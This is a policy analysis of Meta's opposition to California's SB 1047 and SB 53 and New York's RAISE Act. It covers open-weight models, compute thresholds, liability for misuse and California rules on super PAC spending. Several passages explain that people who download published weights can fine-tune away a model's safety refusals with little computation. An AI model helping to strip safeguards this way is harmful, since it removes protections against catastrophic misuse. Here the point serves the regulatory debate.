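# Meta's Opposition to State Frontier AI Bills and Its California Political Spending

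## The state bills, open-weight models and the rules on political spending

Meta Platforms, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, also develops large AI models. In 2024 it opposed SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the most powerful, or "frontier", AI models, arguing that the bill would discourage developers from releasing models openly and would hurt startups. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. In 2025 Meta lobbied on a narrower successor, SB 53, which became law. That year it also began funding super PACs, committees that can spend without limit on elections, to help state politicians friendly to the AI industry. New York meanwhile passed its own frontier safety law, the RAISE Act. Judging Meta's objections and spending takes some knowledge of how AI models reach the public, what each bill required, and California's campaign-finance rules.

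### Frontier models and published weights

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model near the limit of current capability. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes such models as large systems that learn from vast datasets and serve many different applications. A program that only reads X-rays, for example, would not fit that description. "Near the limit" is too vague for a statute, so legislators in both states defined frontier models mainly by the amount of computation used to train them, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are individual arithmetic steps. All three bills set the threshold at 10^26 operations, or a hundred million billion billion. Under SB 53, the count includes the original training run and any later training by the developer (California Legislature, *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models*, 2025).

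Computation is an imperfect proxy for danger, but developers can estimate it before training starts. SB 53 directs a state department to recommend updates to the definition every year, and to consider whether developers can predict the result early and whether outsiders can verify it.

Training produces weights, the numbers that determine how a model turns an input into an output. A developer that keeps the weights private runs the model on its own servers, where it can log requests, block abusive customers, fix a fault for everyone at once or switch the model off. An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has published for download. Anyone with enough hardware can run it, study it or train it further. A startup can build a product on it without paying the developer for each request or sending the developer its customers' data.

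A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up control over how people use them. A downloaded copy works without any connection to the developer, so the developer cannot see what people do with it. Deleting the original files does not affect existing copies, and a corrected version replaces the old one only if users install it. A license can forbid harmful uses, but the developer cannot reliably detect violations. Further training can also weaken the model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests, because that tendency is stored in the same weights. A legal duty that is routine for a company running its own servers may therefore be hard or impossible to meet for a company that has published its weights.

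### SB 1047 and the veto

State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat, introduced SB 1047 on February 7, 2024. The Assembly passed it 48 to 16 on August 28 and the Senate 30 to 9 the next day, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

The bill covered models whose training used more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model, if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could have reset the computing thresholds. Only new legislation could have changed the $100 million floor, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection stressed in its analysis.

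The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), in AGORA's text, set out duties that began before training. A developer first had to secure the model against theft and misuse, build in a way to shut it down, and write a safety protocol and publish a redacted copy. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm". That term covered mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from crimes that a model committed with little human oversight; and other harms of similar gravity. If an unreasonable risk of such harm remained, the developer could not release the model. This prohibition was the core of the bill, because it would have let the state contest a company's judgment that a model was safe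 enough.

The bill would also have required developers to hire outside auditors every year from 2026, send the attorney general a compliance statement signed by a senior officer, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. It would have given legal protection to employees who reported dangers. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models, with one seat for the open-source community, would have approved the state's regulations and guidance. For violations that caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought penalties of up to 10 percent of the cost of the model's training computation, and up to 30 percent for later violations. If that computation cost $100 million, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and then $30 million, apart from any damages.

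Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Elon Musk and Anthropic, a rival developer, gave it cautious support.

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. His main objection in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) was that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. He wanted rules based more firmly on evidence about where AI capabilities were heading. But he accepted much of Wiener's premise. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe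 and that safety protocols were necessary, and he said a California-only approach might well be justified if Congress did nothing.

The reasons Newsom gave in his veto message were largely not Meta's. The message does not mention open-weight models or startups, and comes closest to Meta's case in a general worry about "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement". Newsom's point about small models works against Meta's position, since a law that followed it would have to reach more developers, including the small ones Meta said it wanted to protect. A governor can have reasons that he leaves out of a veto message, so the text does not establish whether industry pressure influenced him. But the veto alone is poor evidence that he found Meta's open-weight argument persuasive.

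### SB 53: disclosure in place of prohibition

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which published its final report in June 2025. SB 53, also by Wiener, was meant to put the group's recommendations into law. FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) dates the bill's introduction to January 7, 2025. The Senate gave final approval on September 13, and LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) lists the vote as 29 to 8. Newsom signed the bill on September 29, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

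The law sets two tiers of developer. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 FLOP. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report with each new frontier model and must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

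The requirements are stricter for large developers, which must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they test for catastrophic risks and what they do when they find them. "Catastrophic risk" here means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments when they release a model, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Only the attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

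SB 53 does not ban the release of any model for being too dangerous. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the bill sets no particular standards for what companies disclose and requires them only to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. Each company sets its own standards, and the state can penalize it for violating them. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the provisions of the earlier bill, SB 1047, that SB 53 dropped: the shutdown requirement, the duties before training, the annual audits, the 72-hour deadline and the penalties tied to training cost.

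According to the committee, late amendments meant to answer opponents' concerns cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and removed independent audits that would have begun in 2030. Anthropic backed the bill. Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, still opposed it, and the California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet opposed it unless the legislature made further changes. The committee cautioned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions.

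### The RAISE Act, as passed and as amended

The RAISE Act has two quite different versions. State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores sponsored the original, which the New York legislature passed in June 2025. It applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models, and, like SB 1047, it banned the deployment of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

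Governor Kathy Hochul signed that bill on December 19, 2025, on the condition that the legislature would rewrite it through agreed changes that New York calls chapter amendments. In her signing memorandum, quoted in the law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the original imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) called her first proposal a complete rewrite and reported that legislative leaders won back some ground before she signed.

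She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026. The new text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaces the original article with one that copies most of SB 53's definitions and duties. It also removes the ban on unreasonably risky models. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

New York's version is still stricter than California's in several respects. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, and later violations can cost up to $3 million each. Large developers must register with a new office in the Department of Financial Services and pay a share of its costs, and the office can write binding rules. But the law firm Davis Polk points out that the New York law has no whistleblower protections. The state was still preparing to enforce the law in late 2026. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported on November 18 that registration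 had opened and that Attorney General Letitia James had announced a dedicated enforcement unit.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as passed | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who carries the main duties** | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP and $100 million in training cost | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers with over $100 million in total training cost | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million |
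| **Ban on releasing models that pose unreasonable risk** | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| **Usual deadline for incident reports** | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| **Maximum civil penalty** | 10% of training computation cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| **Fate** | Vetoed September 29, 2024 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Signed December 19, 2025, then replaced | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |

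Illinois has since enacted a frontier law too, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's and New York's. A national law could override all three, which is known as federal preemption. In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI rules, and DWT names the California and New York laws as likely targets.

### Why Meta had a stake

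Meta is headquartered in California and is a large employer there, so it has an interest in who sits in the state legislature. Whether the state AI laws apply to a company depends less on where it is based. New York's law, for example, covers frontier models developed, deployed or operated in the state.

Size mattered more. Brookings names Meta among the five to eight companies that SB 53 covers, and Meta's revenue is far above $500 million. It is less clear whether a Meta model had crossed 10^26 FLOP when Newsom signed the law. Brookings says no model had. The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* counts three and names OpenAI and xAI as examples of their developers, though its summary also gives a maximum fine of $10 million that is not in the enacted law. The disagreement makes little difference to Meta's incentives, because SB 53 applies as soon as a developer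 begins a training run that it intends to take past the threshold. Any company that planned to compete at the frontier could therefore expect to be covered.

Meta was also the leading American publisher of open weights at the time, through its Llama models. OpenAI and Anthropic kept their main models on their own servers, so they were less exposed to rules about what happens to a model after release. Meta therefore had two interests in these bills, one as a large developer and one as a publisher of weights. If its interest as a publisher drove its opposition, that opposition should have eased once SB 53 dropped the provisions that were hardest on open releases, whereas a general objection to state regulation would have continued.

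### How California regulates political money

California limits how much a company may give to a candidate, but a company may spend any amount on a candidate's behalf if the candidate is not involved in the spending.

For 2025 and 2026, a person, company or committee may give a candidate for the state Senate or Assembly at most $5,900 per election, and a candidate for governor at most $39,200. The Fair Political Practices Commission (FPPC), the state's campaign-finance regulator, lists these limits in *State Contribution Limits and Voluntary Expenditure Ceilings*. Primary and general elections count separately, so a company can give one Assembly candidate up to $11,800 over a full campaign.

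A committee that gives nothing to candidates may accept contributions of any size. This rule makes super PACs possible. A super PAC can take $10 million from one company and spend all of it on advertisements for a candidate, but it may not give that candidate any money. An Assembly candidate who accepts the state's voluntary spending ceiling may spend up to $784,000 in the primary. A super PAC can raise that amount from one donor, while the candidate would need 133 donors who each give the maximum.

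The advertisements must be independent expenditures. The FPPC's *Committee Qualification* (2020), a chapter of its campaign manual, defines these as payments for communications that expressly urge the election or defeat of an identified candidate and that the spender has not coordinated with the candidate who benefits. Coordination includes acting at the candidate's request or agreeing with the campaign on an advertisement's content, timing or audience. In some situations, such as when the spender and the candidate use the same strategy consultant during the campaign, the FPPC presumes coordination unless the spender can show otherwise. Coordinated spending counts as a contribution and may be subject to contribution limits.

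Under the rule, a company can interview candidates about issues that affect it, or even give them money directly, without that alone making its later spending coordinated. It can therefore learn where candidates stand on AI regulation before deciding whom to help, without needing an explicit bargain.

California also requires a sponsored committee to include its sponsor's name in its own. Under the rules in FPPC's *Sponsored Committee Fact Sheet* (2020), an organization is a sponsor if it provides at least 80 percent of a committee's contributions, sets its spending policy, or provides nearly all its administration. Meta's super PAC for California races is called Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California, or META California. As long as Meta supplies at least 80 percent of the money, the committee's official name must identify the company as its sponsor, and the acronym alone would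 not satisfy that rule.

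## Meta's 2024 letter against SB 1047

On June 25, 2024, Rob Sherman, Meta's vice president and deputy chief privacy officer for policy, sent Senator Wiener a five-page letter opposing SB 1047. Meta also sent it to Governor Newsom's staff and to other legislators. According to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, Meta had never before publicly attacked a state's attempt to regulate AI.

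Sherman wrote that Meta shared Wiener's aim of advancing "the safe and responsible development of the most capable AI models", but he objected to the bill's method. Lacourt (2024), in *Californian AI safety bill moving forward despite challenges*, quotes his warning that the bill would make AI "less safe", endanger the open models that startups and small businesses rely on, depend on standards that did not exist, and fragment regulation.

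### The trade groups and the AI Alliance

Meta had followed the bill for months before June but had mostly left the public argument to trade groups such as TechNet and the Chamber of Progress. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection named both groups and the California Chamber of Commerce as opponents a week before Sherman's letter.

These groups had already made many of Sherman's arguments. In a May 8 coalition letter published by the software trade association SIIA (2024), the signers said they shared the goal of safe AI but thought the federal government was the right body to pursue it. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that liability should fall on the person who intended harm, because a developer could not foresee or block every misuse. Chamber of Progress warned in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* that developers would be held responsible for harm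 done by any user of any app built on their model.

Meta also belonged to the AI Alliance, which it launched with IBM and more than 50 other founding members and collaborators, including universities, companies and public bodies such as NASA. Because the membership is so varied, the Alliance's views are not necessarily Meta's. But the Alliance's objections to SB 1047, which it first published in May 2024, cover the technical side of the dispute in more detail than Meta's own remarks to the press.

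The AI Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* singled out two provisions of the bill's spring text. One required developers to be able to shut down a model and everything derived from it, which is impossible once other people have downloaded the weights. The other was a "limited duty exemption", which excused a developer from most of the bill's duties if it could show, before training, that the model would have no hazardous capabilities. The Alliance thought few models, if any, would qualify, because developers had to judge a model that did not yet exist and count capabilities that would appear only after outside experts had modified it to bring them out.

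The Alliance would have preferred that the bill regulate risky uses of AI rather than models. If legislators kept the bill's structure, it wanted them to make the exemption workable for responsible open-source developers. Where the exemption did not apply, it wanted duties to cover only what a developer controls. It also asked for explicit exceptions throughout the bill so that developers could publish models that had adequate safeguards.

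### The version in print when Meta wrote

Legislators amended SB 1047 many times, and some criticisms that were fair in May no longer applied by late June. FastDemocracy lists Assembly amendments on June 5, June 20 and July 3, so the June 20 text had already been published when Sherman sent his letter.

The June amendments gave the Alliance part of what it wanted. They limited the shutdown duty to copies and modified versions that the developer controls, which removed the most obvious obstacle to publishing weights. They also added the open-source seat on the Board of Frontier Models.

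The committee did the opposite of what the Alliance had asked for on the exemption. It agreed that a test before training was confusing, but fixed this by abolishing the exemption, so every developer of a covered model would have to assess its risks. It also made outside audits mandatory from 2028. The earlier text required developers to "refrain" from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The committee thought this might mean only that they had to try, so it prohibited releasing such a model.

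Sherman was therefore writing against a bill that had become easier for open-weight developers on shutdown and stricter for everyone on release.

### Responsibility for other people's misuse

Sherman's central argument was that SB 1047 would discourage the release of models like Llama because it could hold developers liable for what other people did with them. A developer cannot control weights after publishing them, he reasoned, so one facing penalties for misuse would keep its weights private. He concluded that the bill placed "unrealistic obligations on open source providers". GovTech's *Some in Industry Push Back Against California's AI Regulations*, a reprinted San Francisco Chronicle story, also quotes his complaint about "disproportionate obligations on model developers".

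Wiener replied the same day that the bill "doesn't ban open sourcing." Wiener (2024) had explained why a month earlier in *An Open Letter to the AI Community*. He wrote that developers would have to test for catastrophic risks and take reasonable steps to reduce them, but would not have to eliminate them. They would need to be able to shut a model down only while it was in their possession. At a public meeting that spring, he had also said that a developer would not be liable for a model that someone else had significantly fine-tuned, according to Transformer's *Wiener: SB 1047 is 'not looking to cover startups'*.

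The point about shutdown was correct but did not address Sherman's argument about responsibility for harm. The point about fine-tuning addressed it only in part. Under the June 20 text, responsibility passed to the person who modified a model only if the fine-tuning reached a separate computing threshold, which was nearly a third of the threshold for new models. Below that level, the original developer still had to provide reasonable safeguards. The committee supported the bill but doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety across such a wide range of modifications, writing in its analysis, "It is not clear that this is possible."

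Wiener also replied that developers already faced a greater legal risk than SB 1047 would create. In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), a July 1 letter to the startup incubator and the venture capital firm, he pointed out that anyone injured by an AI model of any size could already sue its developer under ordinary tort law. SB 1047 allowed only the attorney general to sue, and only over the largest models. By his account, a developer would be liable only if a catastrophe occurred after it had skipped the safety evaluation or failed to take steps against catastrophic risk.

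Publishing weights may already have carried legal risk before the bill, but SB 1047 would have added to existing liability without replacing any of it. How much this would have mattered to a company deciding whether to publish depends on how a court would have judged "reasonable" safeguards for a model that its developer no longer controlled, and no court had ruled on that.

The legal dispute reflected a disagreement about who is at fault when someone misuses a model. Ahmed Banafa, a professor at San Jose State University, told the Chronicle that a developer should be liable as a carmaker is when its seat belts fail. Anjney Midha, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, thought the bill was more like blaming carmakers for crashes by drivers who had modified their cars. Banafa's comparison fits better if a model can already help design a weapon and a user merely trains away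 its refusals, because the developer built the dangerous ability, but Midha's fits better if the user adds that ability through further training.

The bill's supporters also doubted that punishing the user would be enough. Ari Kagan, who spoke for one of its sponsors at Wiener's public meeting, noted that the catastrophic acts in question were already crimes. He argued that one more law against them would not deter a terrorist group, so the state had to act before the harm occurred.

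Sherman's warning that the bill would make AI less safe depends on the same prediction about open release. In its statement, the Alliance made the usual argument that outsiders who can examine a model's weights find weaknesses its developer missed, so fewer open models would mean fewer people looking for faults. The committee accepted that open models get more outside scrutiny but noted that they are also easier to alter for harmful purposes. Whether open release makes AI safer on balance depends on which effect is larger, and neither side measured either one.

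### The effect on startups

Sherman's argument about startups followed from his argument about liability. Few startups can afford to train a large model, so many build products on models that bigger companies have published. If SB 1047 led those companies to publish less, startups would lose what Sherman called "a key avenue for small businesses and startups to compete". They would have to rent access from the few companies that still offered powerful models, and the market would become more concentrated.

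There was good evidence that people were building on Meta's models. Soon after Llama 3's release in April 2024, the Alliance counted more than 600 modified versions of it on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* reported more than 300 million downloads of Llama. Neither number shows how many businesses relied on the models or what they would have used without them.

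Wiener replied to the letter that the bill "doesn't cover startups." He had added the $100 million threshold for training costs to reassure small companies, and it was a good answer to people who thought such companies would have to comply. The head of Benchmark Labs, a San Diego firm that makes weather forecasts with AI, worried that he would one day be liable if an arsonist used a forecast to start a fire. The bill could have made him liable only if his company had trained a model that cost more than the threshold.

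This did not address Sherman's argument, which holds even if no startup has to comply, because the harm comes through the large companies that supply the models. Wiener responded to it more directly by arguing that the bill would not discourage open release. He also pointed to CalCompute, a public computing service in the bill that would give startups and researchers cheap access to hardware. That would have helped a startup run or adapt a model, but it could not have replaced a model that a larger company had decided not to publish.

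### Testing standards

Sherman's objection to the testing rules applied equally to companies that released their model weights and companies that kept them private. He wrote that there were "no existing benchmarks" for the safety tests the bill required, and that industry and governments were still working out which ones to use. He concluded that the bill was "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist".

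Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, made the same objection in a letter to Wiener in August. Wiener gave his fullest answer in his reply to her, *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024). He cited the safety commitments that leading AI companies had made in Seoul and a detailed draft on managing the misuse of powerful models from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that develops technical standards. He conceded that NIST had not issued final guidance, but argued that the field would keep changing and that a legislature that waited for complete clarity would never pass a law.

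Part of this answer relied on a draft that NIST published in July, after Sherman had written his letter in June. Wiener made a stronger argument when he said that leading companies were already running such tests and had promised to continue. Companies that could test their models voluntarily could also do so under a law, even without a settled benchmark.

A harder problem was how a company could know that it had tested enough. The June 20 text required each developer to choose its own tests and explain why they were sufficient. There was no official test that a company could fail, or pass to prove that it had complied. Sherman's objection had merit on this narrower point. But the lack of standards was a stronger reason to amend the bill than to reject it, because he could have asked for a version that treated an agreed set of tests as proof of compliance.

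### Motives and predictions

Sherman's letter shows that by June 2024 Meta was willing to oppose the bill under its own name, and that it defended open release and startups in doing so. The letter is weak evidence of why Meta opposed the bill, because a company that wanted no regulation at all could have sent the same letter as one that feared for open models.

Banafa thought Meta opposed the bill because it was "trying to avoid spending more time and money on testing". In his reply to the letter, Wiener warned that some people in the industry opposed all AI regulations, even narrow ones, but he did not say this of Meta. Both were outside the company and neither offered evidence of what its executives wanted, so Meta's conduct on later, milder bills is a better guide to its motives.

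Meta's letter also predicted that the bill would drive companies out of California. Wiener answered that moving would achieve little, because the bill applied to any developer doing business in the state, wherever it was based. He added that the industry had made the same threat over California's 2018 privacy law and had then stayed. His legal point addresses relocation, but a company could still have withheld a model from Californians. Lofgren raised that possibility in her letter, which House Science Committee Democrats published. She noted that Meta had recently decided not to release advanced multimodal models in Europe. These models handle images or sound as well as text.

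Her example makes the threat more credible, since Meta had withheld a product from a large market. It is less useful as evidence about open weights in general, because keeping a model out of one region is different from ending publication everywhere. Only ending publication everywhere would have cut off startups in the way Sherman described.

Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and a cofounder of the AI company Databricks, predicted that if the bill became law, foreign open models, probably Chinese, would overtake American ones within a year. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who supported the bill, predicted that AI progress in California would continue to accelerate if it became law. Newsom vetoed the bill, so nobody could test either prediction.

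Wiener largely agreed with Meta that a national law would be better than separate state laws. He told reporters in August that he probably would not have proposed SB 1047 if Congress had acted. They disagreed about what a state should do in the meantime.

### Meta's position in August

In the summer of 2024, legislators strengthened the bill's whistleblower protections after workers at OpenAI and Google complained that existing law covered only reports of illegal conduct. The Markup found that Meta, Microsoft and Google said little about these protections in their long letters to lawmakers. Meta declined the publication's request to speak to Kevin McKinley, who led the company's policy work in California. The companies may not have minded the protections, or may have thought that opposing them publicly would look bad. Sherman's main arguments concerned open release and testing standards,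 so they did not apply to the whistleblower rules.

McKinley met members of the Los Angeles Times editorial board that month. According to the newspaper's *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024), he told them that Meta agreed with Wiener's goals and his description of the bill, but remained worried about its effect on innovation, "particularly on open source innovation". He also called it "a really hard bill to red line and fix", meaning that marking up individual clauses would not be enough.

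Anthropic sent the legislature a list of proposed changes in July. On August 15 Wiener accepted amendments that he said took Anthropic's concerns into account. They removed the penalty for perjury, dropped the planned state regulator and changed the legal standard developers had to meet. Meta declined to discuss the amendments. Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, who also opposed the bill, thought they did little for universities and open-source developers.

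The AI Alliance also remained opposed and later issued a statement supporting a veto, repeating its concerns about open-source developers and startups.

After the bill passed the legislature on August 29, Meta said in an unsigned statement quoted by CalMatters (2024) that the bill would stifle AI development in California, reduce jobs and growth, and break with the state's tradition of supporting open-source work. Meta called it "well intended but not ready to become law". That wording implied that Meta might accept a better draft, although McKinley had said weeks earlier that this one would be hard to fix.

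## What the bill texts required of open-weight developers and startups

Sherman's two main objections to SB 1047 concerned liability for misuse and startups' access to models. Both depended on the assumption that the bill would put heavy duties on companies that publish model weights. Whether it did depends on its definitions, several of which legislators rewrote between June and August.

### Whether Llama was large enough

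SB 1047's main duties applied only to a "covered model" and its derivatives. The two tests for a new model, 10^26 FLOP and $100 million, were the same in the June version and the final text (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 1047*, 2024).

Meta's largest model that summer, Llama 3.1 405B, was below the computing threshold. A common estimate of training computation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. The 6 is a count of operations. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta's paper on the Llama 3 models gives 15.6 trillion tokens, so

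C ≈ 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

Training Llama 3.1 405B took 38 percent of SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The bill would therefore have placed no duties on Meta for publishing the model, or on a startup for adapting it. The exact token count does not affect this conclusion, because a model of this size would pass the threshold only after training on about 41 trillion tokens.

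Andreessen Horowitz (2024), the venture capital firm, used the same model to argue the opposite. In an August 2 letter to Senator Wiener, it listed Llama 3.1 405B among three existing models that exceeded 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and warned that the bill would soon apply to many startups. But 3 × 10^25 was the threshold for fine-tuning a model that was already covered. The threshold for a model's original training was 10^26, and the letter did not list any of the three models as exceeding it.

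The firm also cited a more useful figure, an estimate that the computation used to train AI models was growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a successor to Llama 3.1 405B trained a year later would have used about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP. Sherman's objection is best read as about Meta's next generation of models, so the examples below assume a future Llama that passes both tests.

### What changed between June and August

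Most of the changes that mattered for open weights came on August 15. Nathan Calvin listed them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. The table compares the final bill with the June wording, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection printed in its analysis.

| | June text | Final text |
|---|---|---|
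| **New models covered** | Over 10^26 FLOP and $100 million | Same |
| **Fine-tuned models that counted as new covered models** | At least 3 × 10^25 FLOP | At least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and over $10 million |
| **Standard for the developer** | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" to avoid unreasonable risk |
| **Release ban** | Unreasonable risk that the model "can cause or enable" critical harm | Unreasonable risk that it "will cause or materially enable" critical harm |
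| **Shutdown duty** | Covered models, and derivatives the developer controls | Only covered models and derivatives the developer controls |
| **Civil penalties for safety violations** | No need to show harm | Only for actual harm or an imminent threat |

The change from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" helped developers. "Reasonable assurance" described a result, and the June text specified only that it did not mean full or practical certainty. "Reasonable care" describes conduct, and courts already use it in negligence cases. The final bill listed factors for judging it: the quality of the developer's safety protocol, whether the developer followed it, how it compared with the protocols of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. The comparison with other developers might not have favored Meta. If its main competitors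 kept their weights private, their protocols could include monitoring that Meta could not match.

The June text's shutdown provision already excluded derivatives outside the developer's control, and an unmodified copy counted as a derivative. But the provision also listed "a covered model" without that limit, so it was unclear whether copies outside the developer's control were excluded until the August wording settled the question.

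The final bill also limited the cybersecurity and incident-reporting duties to derivatives that the developer controlled. Two other provisions applied no matter who held the derivative. A developer had to take reasonable care to put in place safeguards that would prevent derivatives from causing critical harm, and it could not release a model if there was an unreasonable risk that a derivative would cause such harm. Sherman's argument about liability depends on these two provisions, which the August amendments softened but kept.

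The bill would also have voided any contract term that shifted liability for a violation to someone else in exchange for access to the developer's products. Meta therefore could not have used Llama's license to make users pay for Meta's own violations.

The attorney general could sue over any violation, but could seek civil penalties only if it caused harm or an imminent threat. Injunctions had no such requirement, although Calvin noted that California courts grant them only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. The state could therefore have asked a court to block a release before anyone was hurt. This was probably the most important remedy for open weights, since no later order could recall copies already downloaded.

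### A startup that spends $2 million on fine-tuning

Suppose Meta publishes a covered Llama and a startup spends $2 million fine-tuning it to process insurance claims. Under the final bill the startup is not a "developer", so it does not have to write a safety protocol, hire an auditor or send the attorney general a compliance statement. The supporters' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* gives the same reading for anyone who spends less than $10 million on fine-tuning. According to Calvin, fine-tuning that someone else did before the startup downloaded the model would not count toward the startup's total. The startup would still face ordinary lawsuits if its product injured someone.

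The June text would also have exempted the startup, though less securely. If 10^26 FLOP costs exactly $100 million, $2 million buys 2 × 10^24 FLOP, a fifteenth of the fine-tuning threshold. But the June text set no minimum cost for fine-tuning, so smaller companies would have come closer to the threshold as computing prices fell. From 2027, a state agency could also have lowered the threshold. The agency could not change the $10 million minimum that legislators added in August.

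Andreessen Horowitz claimed that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law, because the definition of a derivative included copies with modifications unrelated to fine-tuning and set no minimum for those modifications. The firm confused the models the bill covered with the people who had duties under it. The broad definition of "derivative" increased what the original developer had to consider, but it did not make the person who changed the model a developer.

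The bill's drafting makes Meta's responsibility for the startup's version less clear. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Legislature Passes Bills Regulating AI* (2024) reproduces the final definition, under which a fine-tuned copy is a derivative if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million. Taken literally, this excludes the $2 million version unless it qualifies another way, such as by being combined with other software. The supporters' summary instead treats any modified version as a derivative. Legislators probably did not intend to hold Meta responsible for expensive changes but not cheap ones, though a court would have had to decide. The literal reading would not have helped Meta much, because Meta's tests still had to address modifications after training, including fine-tuning, and Meta still had to consider whether the original model would materially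 enable a critical harm.

### A company that spends $15 million on fine-tuning

A company that spends $15 million passes the cost test, but it becomes a developer only if it also uses at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP. At one dollar per 10^18 FLOP, it could buy only half that amount, so it would not be a developer.

At the higher price, the company has no obligations under the bill. Its model meets the definition of a derivative, and Meta, as the original developer, must consider the risks of such models before it publishes the weights. At the lower price, the company has trained a new covered model. It must have its own safety protocol and a way to shut down the copies it controls, test the model before release, undergo annual audits, and sign a compliance statement. It is also subject to the release ban.

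Writing for Encode Justice, another of the bill's sponsors, Sunny Gandhi said in *Setting the Record Straight* that responsibility passes to the fine-tuner when training costs exceed $10 million. This summary omits the computing test. He also wrote that the original developer would then no longer be responsible. That follows from the bill's definitions to the extent that the new model is no longer a derivative of Meta's, but no clause released Meta if its own model had materially enabled the harm.

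The company might not know in advance whether it would cross the threshold, since the cost test used average market prices at the start of fine-tuning. But a business with $15 million to spend on computing can count its operations, and few startups would face this uncertainty.

### A stranger who removes the safeguards

If Meta publishes a covered model, an outsider can train away its refusals, sometimes with very little computation. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited OpenAI's guidance that a model's behavior starts to change after 50 to 100 training examples, which the committee put at roughly 200,000 tokens. By the formula above, training a 405-billion-parameter model on that many tokens takes about 5 × 10^17 FLOP, while the fine-tuning threshold is some 60 million times higher. That much training may not remove every safeguard, but the gap is so large that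 such a person would almost never have met the threshold for being a developer.

The stranger therefore has no duties under SB 1047, though criminal law and ordinary liability still apply. Meta's duties fall mostly before release. It must have a testing procedure that covers modified versions, assess whether the model could materially enable a critical harm, and take reasonable care to implement safeguards. It may not release the model if an unreasonable risk remains. After release, it must reassess its procedures every year and continue its audits, but it does not have to shut down the stranger's copy.

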